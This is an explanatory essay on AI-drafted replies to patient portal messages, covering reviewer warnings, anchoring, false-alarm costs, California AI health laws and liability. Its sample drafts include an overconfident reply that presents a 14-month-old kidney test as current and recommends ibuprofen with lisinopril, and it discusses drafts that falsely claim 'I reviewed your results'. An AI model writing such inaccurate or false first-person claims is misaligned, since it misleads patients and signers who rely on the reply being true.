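The right advice about ibuprofen depends on the patient's kidney result. The usual measure is the eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, and a value below 60 can indicate chronic kidney disease. *Specification, validation, and adherence of quality indicators*, a study of ibuprofen and similar painkillers in people with knee arthritis, reports that several guidelines advise strictly avoiding these drugs when the eGFR is below 30. Between 30 and 59, it is uncertain whether patients need to avoid them strictly.

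Even summaries of the guidance differ. *Non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs among chronic kidney disease patients* reports that guidelines, including those of the international kidney group KDIGO, recommend avoiding these drugs for most people with chronic kidney disease. It also warns about combining them with certain diuretics or with the class of blood pressure drugs that includes lisinopril. The practice points from KDIGO (2024) are less absolute, advising clinicians to weigh benefits against harms when prescribing drugs that can damage the kidneys and to limit potentially harmful over-the-counter medicines.

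An overconfident draft might read:

> Yes, you can take ibuprofen for your knee. Your kidney function is normal, so a short course is safe with lisinopril. You can take 400 mg up to three times a day with food. I hope you feel better soon!

This draft is short and friendly, and a reviewer in a hurry might well send it. But it presents a 14-month-old result as current and recommends a dose without asking what she has already taken.

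An over-hedged draft might read:

> Ibuprofen may not suit everyone who takes lisinopril. It could affect your kidneys or blood pressure, although many people may tolerate it. You might want to speak with your doctor before taking it.

Nothing in the reply is false, but it refers the patient back to the doctor she has just written to, and she still doesn't know whether to take the tablets tonight.

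A draft that follows the rule might read:

> I'm sorry your knee is hurting. Please hold off on ibuprofen for now, because taking it with lisinopril can strain your kidneys and raise your blood pressure. Acetaminophen (Tylenol), at the dose on the packet, is usually a better choice for you. Have you taken any ibuprofen already? How much were you planning to take, and for how many days? If you've been vomiting or drinking much less than usual, please call the office today instead of replying here. If your kidneys are working well, a few low doses of ibuprofen may be fine, but there is no exact figure for the risk and doctors disagree about it. If acetaminophen doesn't help enough, we can decide together what to try next.

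The reviewer note beside it would be:

> The last kidney test was 14 months ago, and the clinic's limit is 12 months. The patient needs to know whether you will order a new test or accept the old result. The current medication list includes no diuretic, and there is no record of liver disease or an acetaminophen allergy.

If the reviewer skips the note, the patient waits for an answer about ibuprofen and takes acetaminophen in the meantime. Her knee may hurt more for a few days, but the reply doesn't expose her to the risk that the old test can't rule out. The draft doesn't promise a blood test, because nobody has ordered one. Some clinicians will feel that she should know her test is out of date, and they can tell her so when they give her their decision.

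The third reply is also much longer than the other two, and many physicians would shorten it. The paragraph about low doses is the best one to cut. Doctors differ on the question, but the patient can't use that information until someone has decided about her kidney test. A reviewer who orders a new test could reasonably save that paragraph for the message with the result.

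## Which warnings and screen layouts help reviewers

A reviewer note helps only if it lowers the share of errors that reviewers miss. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people checked other kinds of AI answers, and in some of those, warnings made people check less.

### Confidence scores

Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of displaying a model's uncertainty on 192 US adults. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which had answered four of them incorrectly. Before deciding, they could open the links in the AI's answer or search the web.

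A quarter of the participants saw the answers alone. Another quarter also saw a bar with one uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own percentage. For the last group, red shading marked the words the model had given a low probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Answered correctly |
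|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step of the argument | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI both when the AI was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%), so people trusted the AI more but were no better at telling good answers from bad.

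The step-level diagram reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group with no uncertainty display, and also searched the web less. They didn't agree with the AI any more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest these participants treated the diagram as a kind of check.

None of these participants worked in medicine, and the questions were deliberately too hard for most laypeople. One person reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. A physician reviewing drafts would recognise some errors unaided and could check the patient's chart. The scores were also uncalibrated and came from different methods, so better scores might have helped more.

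Hospitals have little reason to shade low-probability words in a draft, since the words of an invented test result can have high probabilities and would stay unshaded.

### Citations

In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, sources were associated with bad decisions as well as good ones, although showing a source seems better than showing a score because the reviewer can read it. The 46 physicians marked whether the passages that CORA cited supported its answer before they decided whether to change their own answers.

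| Situation | Physician judged at least one source supportive | Physician judged no source supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The physicians had good reason to give weight to the sources, since CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most raters found a supportive source and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. But a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

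The experiment doesn't prove that citations caused the physicians to give up right answers, because no group saw the answers without citations. The physicians also judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have judged its sources more favorably. The figures for resisting wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

In a portal draft, a reviewer who sees a link beside "Your kidney function is normal" may feel less need to open it and check the test date.

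Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with AI diagnoses, although the explanations often contained errors. According to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Checking a date printed beside a test result is much easier than judging whether a textbook paragraph supports a diagnosis.

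### Linking each doubt to an action

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a display that lists the doubtful parts of an AI-written text in order of priority. Selecting one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching a source or asking another model.

Eighteen students each checked two texts about people, historical events or science, as if preparing them for a teammate. They could make up to five checks on each text. For one text they used U-Lens, and for the other they saw only a label on each sentence rating its support as low, medium or high. Both displays used the same scoring model.

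With U-Lens, the task took an average of 22.3 minutes instead of 28.8. On average, students wasted 0.13 of their five checks on statements that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They also found the work less mentally demanding. Their judgments were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% with the labels, but the study was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

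The students took the main recommended action in only 43 of 90 checks. Ten of them said the cards also helped them decide what to ask or look for, so the low rate isn't necessarily a failure. Eight complained that the cards contained too much information. One said the system's reason for judging something to be a problem mattered most.

Clinicians know far more about their patients than these students knew about their topics, so the time savings may not carry over. But the comparison suggests that people can use a specific warning more easily than a general one. A reader who sees a label such as "low support" still has to work out which part of the sentence is doubtful and how to check it.

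### Why unmarked text looks checked

Marks can also make people read unmarked text less carefully. U-Lens hadn't marked one sentence that contained a factual error, and a student said of it, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. But a third, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems that the software had missed.

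Reviewers can't tell from the screen whether an unmarked sentence passed a check, contains an error that the check missed, or was never checked. In the ibuprofen case, a mark on the old kidney test would make the rest of the draft look as if it had passed, even if the draft failed to ask about vomiting.

Radiologists have decades of experience with computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Correct marks reduce the number of cancers that readers miss, according to *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*. But *Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2015 study of 271 radiologists and more than 300,000 patients that found no overall benefit from CAD and a fall in sensitivity (the share of cancers found).

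One possible reason is that people stop searching too early after seeing a wrong mark, as *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes how US regulators anticipated part of the problem by requiring radiologists to interpret the images before seeing the marks, and not to dismiss a finding because CAD had left it unmarked. Current AI is much more accurate than those systems, but that accuracy could make unmarked areas look even safer.

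### When flags do more harm than good

A hospital can calculate how much less carefully its reviewers could read unflagged drafts before the flags did net harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and reviewers miss half of them, so 25 are sent. The hospital then adds a detector that flags 15 of the 50, and reviewers miss only a tenth of those, or 1.5 on average. The result depends on what happens to the other 35:

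| Share of the 35 unflagged errors that reviewers miss | Unflagged errors sent | All errors sent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.5 | 19 | 6 fewer |
| 60% | 21 | 22.5 | 2.5 fewer |
| 67% | 23.5 | 25 | None |
| 80% | 28 | 29.5 | 4.5 more |

The flags do net harm if reviewers now miss more than 67% of the unflagged errors. In general, this happens when

$$u > \frac{m - s f}{1 - s}$$

Here *m* is the share of errors that reviewers missed before the flags, *s* is the share the detector flags, and *f* and *u* are the shares of flagged and unflagged errors that reviewers miss. In the example, the limit is (0.5 − 0.3 × 0.1) / 0.7, or 0.67.

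The margin between 50% and 67% assumes that, without flags, reviewers would miss the errors the detector finds as often as any others. The detector may instead find errors that are easy to spot. Suppose that, without flags, reviewers would have missed only 3 of the 15 flagged errors. The other 22 missed errors would then be among the 35 unflagged ones, so reviewers were already missing 63% of those. The flags would now prevent only 1.5 missed errors, and a rise of just over four points in the miss rate for unflagged errors would cancel the benefit. Hospitals should therefore judge a detector by how many errors it helps reviewers catch that they would otherwise miss.

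On these numbers, a detector that flagged 28 of the 50 errors couldn't cause reviewers to miss more errors overall, even if they sent every unflagged draft unread. They would miss 2.8 of the flagged errors and all 22 others, or 24.8 in total, compared with 25 without the detector. The SPANUQ probe built by Zhang and colleagues caught nearly that share of errors, but only by flagging a fifth of all claims. With eight claims per draft, that would average 1.6 flags per draft, and reviewers would soon stop reading them closely.

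### The cost of false alarms

Checking software also raises many mistaken flags. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 automatic flags on medical answers and found that 284 (47%) marked true errors, while 235 were mistakes by the checker. Most of the rest came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

At that rate, the 15 correct flags in the example would come with about 17 false ones. If each flag takes a minute to check, reviewers would spend 32 minutes per 1,000 drafts to stop six errors, which is a good use of their time.

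Reviewers can spend much more time per error stopped if errors are rarer or the detector is less accurate. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of computer-aided detection (CAD) marks. If the same share of flags on drafts were false, the 15 correct flags would come with about 560 false ones. Checking them all would take more than nine hours, or about 96 minutes for each error stopped. In theory, this could still be worthwhile, since the earlier example valued the harm from each error at 200 minutes.

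A reviewer who has dismissed 38 flags in a row will probably dismiss the next one too. If reviewers began to miss half the flagged errors, the same share they missed before flags were added, those nine hours would prevent no additional errors.

Some correct flags aren't worth a reviewer's attention. The Stanford checker built by Chen and colleagues also flags messages that lack empathy or are too short. These flags are useful for improving the prompt, but reviewers learn to skim notes that mix them with warnings about dangerous errors.

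Agreement between systems can help a hospital choose which flags to show. In the cardiology study, points that the checker flagged in all four versions of the question-answering system were true errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for points flagged in only one version.

### Asking for the clinician's answer first

By the time a flag appears, the reviewer may already have accepted the draft's advice. Changing what the reviewer does or sees before reading the draft can make anchoring less likely. The most direct way is to ask for the clinician's own answer first. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research that found this reduces over-reliance.

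The evidence that this improves medical decisions is mixed. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a customised GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, and the other saw it after.

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the group that saw the AI first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

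Anchoring could still be harmful. GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as either group did with its help, so moving towards its answers usually improved a physician's score. The trial didn't report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, which matter most for a safety check. In the dermatology experiment, physicians who answered first still gave up some right answers when CORA was wrong.

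Physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI did. That difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. In radiology, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) found that requiring a provisional decision did not lengthen the task, but the radiologists who made one considered the AI's advice less useful.

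Even a small delay matters for portal messages because the time savings are already doubtful. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found no overall difference in the time clinicians took with and without a language model. Asking reviewers to type a full answer first would also defeat the purpose of the draft.

A hospital could ask the reviewer for only the decision before showing the draft. For the ibuprofen question, the reviewer would read the patient's message and choose "allow", "hold off" or "need more information". If one message in five needs such a choice and each choice takes ten seconds, this adds an average of two seconds per message. Choosing first would also make the reviewer think about urgency before reading a calm reply.

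The system should write the draft without seeing the reviewer's opinion, because a draft that copies that opinion cannot alert the reviewer to a mistake. When Everett and colleagues gave GPT-4 a physician's answers along with the case, its list of diagnoses, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When it hadn't seen any answers, its list included all three of a matched physician's diagnoses in only 3% of cases.

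These measures may matter more under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, time pressure strengthened anchoring. The extra step is therefore likely to be most needed in busy clinics, although staff there are also likely to resent it most.

### Record facts, blanks and alternatives

If the screen showed the relevant facts from the patient's record above the draft, reviewers could think about the patient before reading the advice. For example, they would see "Last kidney test: 14 months ago" before reading a draft telling the patient they can take ibuprofen.

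Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, tested a related layout that puts charts of the patient's data beside the sentences they explain. The draft also notes any missing data. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports written by the open model Qwen3-8B. They changed only about 8% of the text and found no safety-critical problems, but their ratings showed no significant time saving over writing the reports themselves. The researchers think this was because the physicians felt responsible for checking everything.

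Experiments outside the clinic also give some support for showing evidence with the text. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), web search results helped readers detect false statements by a language model, though they then rated the model less favourably. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions faster when key facts were highlighted, but the paper cites earlier work in which poorly chosen highlights made people less accurate. None of these experiments tested whether it is better to show the facts before the draft.

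Leaving a blank where the reviewer must make a decision goes further, because the reviewer can't accept a number that isn't there. With a blank, the eye surgeon who let "1 week" stand would have had to type an interval, presumably two weeks. The chronic disease reports used a version of this, in which the physician chose the follow-up interval from a menu. But every report had the menu, so the study can't show how much difference it made or how long it took to use.

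Filling in a blank probably takes a few seconds once the clinician has decided what to enter, and the software can block sending until it is filled. The AI should leave blanks only for decisions such as a dose, an interval or whether to order a test. Many clinicians would rather type the reply themselves than fill in six blanks.

Offering two options might also make reviewers less likely to anchor on a single answer. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), the preprint of the GPT-4 trial, explains that the model listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps to broaden physicians' thinking. Both groups using AI outscored physicians working without it, who averaged 75%. But no group received only one suggestion, so the trial can't show whether the longer list helped.

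Two complete drafts would roughly double the reading, so it would be better to offer alternative versions of one sentence. These can still mislead, because a reviewer choosing between three and seven days of ibuprofen may not consider whether the patient should take it at all. Alternatives therefore suit questions on which doctors are known to differ, and one of them should usually be to wait or ask for more information.

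Blanks are probably the best of these designs to start with. They add no text to read, and a reviewer in a hurry can't ignore them. For messages where wrong advice could cause serious harm, it is worth testing whether reviewers should make a quick decision before they see the draft.

### What a reviewer note should contain

These experiments suggest a short note with four parts. For example, suppose a draft tells a patient that a heart scan found severe narrowing of a valve, but the report called it moderate:

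| Part of the note | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim | "Your scan showed severe narrowing of the valve." |
| The reason for doubt | The scan report gives a lower grade. |
| The record entry | Heart ultrasound, 3 March: "moderate aortic stenosis" |
| The action | Change "severe" to "moderate", or open the full report. |

The note should quote the claim because a warning about the whole draft doesn't show the reviewer where to look, and a single word may not mean much alone. One U-Lens user objected to sentence labels by asking, "what exactly are you questioning?" The note's reason for questioning the claim should be a specific problem that the reviewer can confirm or reject.

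The note should quote the record entry's exact words and give its date. In the cardiology study, many of the true errors were near misses, such as a shifted numerical cut-off or a recommendation that had become stronger or weaker. A link alone would make the reviewer open another page to find a difference of one word. If the software found no entry, the note should list the places searched.

The action should be something the reviewer can do immediately, such as correcting a word, ordering a test or adding a question.

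The note should be visible without a click. In the mammogram search experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants who could call up CAD marks did so in only 34% of trials, and this arrangement brought little benefit.

When the software finds nothing wrong, it should display a line such as "Compared with the chart: medicines and test dates. Not checked: urgency or missing questions." instead of "No problems found", which would suggest that it had checked the whole draft. *The message matters* cites evidence that people search mammograms more thoroughly when told that the computer-aided detection (CAD) system is less accurate. The same might be true of drafts, although reviewers will eventually stop noticing a line that is identical on every message.

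## What the signer answers for and what a draft may say in the signer's name

When software leaves a reviewer to check for urgency or missing questions, the signer answers for whatever the reviewer misses. In most respects, US law treats an AI-drafted reply like any other medical advice. In California, for example, physicians must meet the standard of care, which is the skill and care that other reasonably careful physicians would show in the same circumstances. They may use AI as a tool and advise patients without seeing them if the advice meets that standard, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026).

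If a doctor tells the patient on lisinopril that she can take ibuprofen, the legal question is whether a careful doctor would have first checked the date of her kidney test, no matter who wrote the message. Only a licensed human may practise medicine in California, so the software can't be held responsible in the doctor's place.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California also has a law, AB 3030, specifically about AI-generated messages to patients. The governor signed it in September 2024. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must put a prominent disclaimer at the start of each message and explain how to reach a human. Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters don't need one.

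Most drafts discussed so far would be exempt from this rule. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) does not require the disclaimer if the message was "read and reviewed by a human licensed or certified health care provider". Lawmakers added this exemption while amending the bill, according to the Medical Board of California (2024).

The exemption assumes that review turns the AI's text into the clinician's own advice. That is reasonable when a doctor opens the chart, corrects the draft and sends it. But the law doesn't define "reviewed". It sets no minimum time, and it doesn't require the reviewer to open the chart or to be the person who signs. Reviewers in experiments often accepted wrong advice, yet a doctor who reads the ibuprofen draft for 20 seconds and sends it seems to qualify for the same exemption as one who finds the old kidney test.

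If the exemption were removed, every reply that began as a draft would need a disclaimer, even if the doctor had rewritten all of it, and patients would probably stop reading the disclaimers. A better definition of review might help more. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), Texas has adopted one for behaviour analysts, who must personally verify that AI-derived treatment information is accurate and evidence-based, then document this in the client's file. Such a note would take longer to write than many portal replies, but hospitals could ask for one when the advice concerns a high-risk drug.

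AB 3030 covers only disclosure. A doctor whose reply qualifies for the exemption can still be negligent.

### What professional bodies expect

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors. Boards may follow its guidance when they judge a complaint, though the guidance isn't law. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (FSMB, 2024) holds the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm.

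Under this guidance, a physician who follows an AI's recommendation should be able to give a reason for doing so. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. For the ibuprofen question, the physician could give as a reason that the patient's kidney function was normal last month and she wants three low doses, but not that the draft allowed it.

Under the guidance, physicians should also document why they departed from an AI's recommended treatment. This makes sense for a diagnostic tool but would work badly for portal drafts, because clinicians in the Stanford pilot left about four in five unused. If they had to justify each unused draft, ignoring a bad one would take more work than sending it. Hospitals could avoid this by storing unused drafts automatically, so a board could see what the doctor rejected without a written explanation.

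The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published a framework on liability for clinical AI in October 2026. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). It also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which commit one party to cover another's legal losses. Under such a clause, a hospital could have to pay for a fault that a court had attributed to the vendor. The framework covers AI failures as well as decisions and actions involving AI, according to *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026). It doesn't bind courts, but doctors can use it when they negotiate.

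### Laws from 2025 and 2026

California's AB 1979, signed on 30 September 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, requires health facilities and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians keep their independent professional judgment when AI informs care. The law covers systems whose output aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. That definition excludes systems that only book appointments, but seems to include one that drafts advice to a patient about ibuprofen.

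An earlier version of the bill would have required reasonable steps to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on AI output. Lawmakers deleted that requirement in July, according to the California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). The remaining text protects a clinician's ability to exercise judgment but doesn't ensure that the clinician uses it on each message. A hospital might comply by letting doctors discard any draft, even if many of them rarely have time to check drafts for problems.

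Some other states have stricter rules for mental health. Maine bars mental health professionals from using AI to make therapeutic communications, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A therapist there would need legal advice before using an AI draft to answer a patient's question about therapy, even if they had reviewed it carefully. According to Akerman, Texas has had disclosure requirements for AI since January 2026. A hospital with patients in several states therefore can't assume that California's exemption applies everywhere.

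The law is less settled on who pays for harm. States introduced about 20 bills on liability for AI tools in the first half of 2026 and had passed none when Manatt Health counted them. One Missouri bill would have extended malpractice to negligent or excessive reliance on AI. Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive law on AI liability either, so ordinary negligence law decides most of these cases.

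### Whether the signer can fairly take all the blame

Suppose a hospital gives a doctor 40 drafts a day and 20 minutes to deal with them. Checking each draft against the chart takes two minutes, so checking them all would take 80. The doctor has to skip most of the checks, and one day an error that a check would have caught harms a patient.

It seems unfair to blame only the doctor for this. To be fully responsible for a reply, a signer needs enough time to check it, access to the information that would reveal an error, and the power to change, delay or discard the draft without penalty. A doctor who lacks any of these may still have made a mistake, but the hospital made that mistake much more likely.

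The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of situation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Portal drafting is a plausible example because the patient sees only the signer's name.

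The main objection is that a doctor's duty to a patient can't be delegated. The patient has no relationship with the software company and doesn't know how many messages her doctor received that day. If a doctor's duty shrank as the inbox filled, patients at the busiest clinics would have the least protection. The doctor can also ignore the draft, call the patient or tell the hospital that the workload is unsafe. A coalition of hospitals and physicians argued similarly, in a letter published by the California Hospital Association, that health professionals already "retain full oversight and responsibility".

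This objection is right about what the signer owes the patient, but it doesn't follow that the signer should take all the blame. A hospital can owe its doctors enough time to answer patients carefully, and if it doesn't give them that time, it can share the blame for a careless answer.

California came close to enacting AB 2575, which would have barred developers of clinical AI, and the hospitals that deploy it, from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a superseding cause of harm. A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. Under this defence, a vendor could argue that its faulty draft did no damage until a doctor failed to correct it.

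The June version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would not have excused the clinician. Defendants could still have presented evidence about how much of the fault was someone else's. If a jury found the doctor 60% at fault and the vendor 40%, the vendor would still have been liable, but a successful superseding-cause defence would have reduced its share to zero. The union National Nurses United supported the bill as a way to stop companies from making a "scapegoat" of the worker who used the tool.

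The governor vetoed AB 2575 on the day he signed AB 1979. He objected to a separate part of the bill, under which the state's Labor Commissioner would have decided whether employers had punished workers for overriding AI. His veto message didn't discuss the liability clause, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out. Vendors can therefore still try the defence, though they may struggle to win with it. Courts usually ask whether the later event was foreseeable, and published experiments now make it easy to foresee that a busy reviewer will miss an error. California law already prevents developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

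The two views of responsibility lead to different obligations:

| | If the signer alone answers for the reply | If responsibility depends on the means to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Training, reports on the tool's performance and regular reviews of how well it works | All of these, plus time to open the chart, freedom to discard drafts, and a share of the blame when it provides neither |
| Vendor | A clear account of what the tool is for and where it fails | The same, plus a record of the data behind each draft and liability for faults that a careful reviewer couldn't see |

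The FSMB's guidance already recommends everything in the hospital's first column. From January 2027, a second California law, SB 503, will require vendors to give hospitals information about a tool's intended uses, training data, performance and limitations, mainly to help prevent biased care. Reed Smith's lawyers expect hospitals to welcome this because vendors are generally unwilling to provide such information. AB 2575 would also have let individual clinicians request much of it from their employers. Without that right, signers depend on the hospital to pass on what it learns.

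The same harmful reply can have different causes. If the hospital's prompt omitted the kidney test and the reviewer had no time to open the chart, most of the fault is the hospital's. If a note beside the draft gave the date of the test and the reviewer had time to read it, much more of the fault is the reviewer's. Nobody can tell these cases apart afterwards unless the hospital keeps the prompt, the draft, the note and the sent reply. The FSMB similarly recommends that developers build tools that medical boards can audit.

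### Which sentences a draft can write for the signer

A draft can be medically correct and still contain false statements about the signer. "I reviewed your results" is false if the signer hasn't reviewed them, and "I'm not worried about this" is false if the signer hasn't made that judgment. Emory's original instruction to write as a provider who knows the patient well made such sentences more likely.

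A simple test for each sentence in a draft is whether it would be true if the signer only read the draft and sent it. In general, the draft can state what the record shows, but it should leave acts, judgments and promises for the signer to supply or confirm.

| Sentence | Would it be true? | What the draft should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Your last kidney test, in October 2025, was normal." | Yes, if the record agrees | Keep the sentence and its date |
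| "I reviewed your results." | No | Give the relevant result and let the signer add the claim |
| "I'm not worried about this." | Only if the signer has thought about it and agrees | Leave a blank for the signer's assessment |
| "I've spoken to your cardiologist." | No | Leave it out |
| "I'll call you tomorrow." | Only if the signer intends to | Leave a blank for the next step |

Changing "I reviewed your results" to "Your results have been reviewed" doesn't solve the problem, because the passive version makes the same claim and also hides who is supposed to have done the review.

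Medical advice is the hardest case. A draft has to include judgments, such as "Please hold off on ibuprofen for now", to answer the patient's question. The signer makes this recommendation by sending it, so it isn't false in the way "I reviewed your results" can be, but the signer may not have considered it. Hospitals could allow cautious temporary advice in the draft and require the signer to fill in a blank for reassurance or permission, such as "you can take it for ___ days", because unconsidered permission is more likely to hurt someone than unconsidered caution.

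The AI also shouldn't apply the test too literally. "I'm sorry your knee is hurting" reports a feeling, but it is ordinary politeness, and the patient won't base a medical decision on it. "We can decide together what to try next" is a small promise that most doctors would be happy to make, though a covering doctor who won't be there next week should change it.

A blank requires the signer to decide something, whereas reviewers would soon automatically tick a checkbox that reads "I have reviewed the relevant results." The hospital would then have a signed statement to use against them, which would protect the hospital without making the reply any safer.

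False statements of this kind can also persist in the medical record and in later drafts. The FSMB reports that inadequate medical records were the basis for 6% of state boards' disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019, and it expects physicians to check AI-written records for accuracy. If a doctor sends "I reviewed your kidney results" without reviewing them, and the next prompt includes the thread, the AI's next draft could rely on that supposed review to reassure the patient again.

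California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, prohibits AI from using terms that imply that a licensed human is providing its advice, and each use counts as a separate violation, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 489*. An automatic reply written as though by a doctor would seem to break this rule. The rule probably doesn't apply if a doctor reviews and sends the reply, because a licensed human is then providing the advice. But AB 489 doesn't explicitly exempt reviewed messages, and it's unclear how a licensing board would treat a reply that the doctor had barely read.

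AI developers' own rules on honesty don't settle the matter either. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty standards to sincere assertions and makes allowances for persuasive writing and role-play that a user has set up. OpenAI's Model Spec instructs its models not to mislead the user. In portal drafting, the user is the reviewer, who knows that an AI wrote "I reviewed your results" and so isn't misled. The patient doesn't know this and takes the sentence as a sincere statement by the doctor. A drafting model therefore needs a rule that considers what the final reader will believe.

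### When a nurse reviews for a physician

In a clinic with a shared inbox, a nurse might review a draft that goes out under a physician's name. AB 3030's exemption seems to allow this without a disclaimer, because it requires only that some licensed or certified provider review the message. The patient would receive a reply in which "I" refers to a physician who neither wrote nor read it.

The simplest solution is for the nurse to sign. If the nurse writes "I'm a nurse on Dr Lee's team", the patient knows who is answering, and any later "I" refers to the person who did the work. Patients in studies reviewed by Guo and colleagues complained that specific providers were hard to reach, and clinicians said delegating messages complicated communication. An accurate signature might help a little with both.

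Signing doesn't let a nurse make decisions that require a physician. If the ibuprofen answer depends on whether to accept an old kidney test, the nurse has to ask the physician or follow a protocol the physician has approved. The reply can include "Dr Lee recommends" only if Dr Lee has made that recommendation or approved the protocol behind it. A physician who signs the message should at least read the clinical part.

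Some people who review drafts have no licence. Hu and colleagues' review lists 14 medical assistants among the users in the Colorado pilot, with 12 nurses and 93 physicians and advanced practice providers. California doesn't license medical assistants, so a draft read only by a medical assistant would probably need the disclaimer. AB 1979, as amended in July, also bars clinics from using AI to guide unlicensed staff in tasks that legally require a licence. So although a medical assistant could send a drafted reply about parking, sending drafted advice about ibuprofen might break the law even with a disclaimer.

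In a shared inbox, the software writes the draft before anyone knows who will review it, so it could avoid first-person claims and add the signature once somebody opens the message. It would also need to route drafts that require a physician's decision to a physician rather than to whoever is free.

### What patients want to know about the AI

The FSMB advises physicians to tell patients when and how they use AI. California law requires less: the Medical Practice Act doesn't require specific notice of AI use, and AB 3030 exempts reviewed messages. A hospital can comply with both laws and still leave patients unaware that software wrote most of a reply.

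Patients are unlikely to recognize on their own that an AI drafted a message. In one survey reviewed by Hu and colleagues, 392 members of the US public tried to distinguish GPT-3.5's replies from human replies and were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another study, patient advisers couldn't tell whether a human or an AI had written 76% of the messages.

The largest study in their review tested how disclosure affects satisfaction. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) showed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee replies to three invented messages, which ranged from minor to serious. Physicians wrote some of the replies, and GPT-3.5 drafted the others, which two physicians reviewed and lightly edited. Participants preferred the AI drafts however serious the topic was and whether or not they were told about the AI, though telling them lowered satisfaction slightly.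 They preferred the shortest of the disclosure statements they saw.

This is good evidence that a brief disclosure wouldn't ruin patients' opinion of a helpful reply, but much weaker evidence about whether they want to be told about the AI. People can be slightly less satisfied after learning something and still be glad they were told. Members of an advisory committee may also be unusually interested in how their hospital works. Nobody in the study had to act on the advice or discovered that it was wrong, and a patient who learns about the AI only after a mistake might feel very differently.

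A smaller study had a similar result on labels. Five volunteers preferred a chatbot's answers about prostate enlargement to those of urologists, but gave higher empathy scores to answers labelled as human. With so few people, this suggests only that a label can change how readers perceive similar text.

Labeling a reply as AI-drafted makes patients a little less happy with it, even if they otherwise like it. Hospitals may understandably want to omit the label, but satisfaction that depends on patients not knowing who wrote the reply is a poor reason to withhold that information. A patient who knows that software drafted a message may also be quicker to question an error, such as a mention of a vaccine she never had. But she shouldn't have to act as the safety check, and a disclaimer doesn't reduce the signer's responsibility to her.

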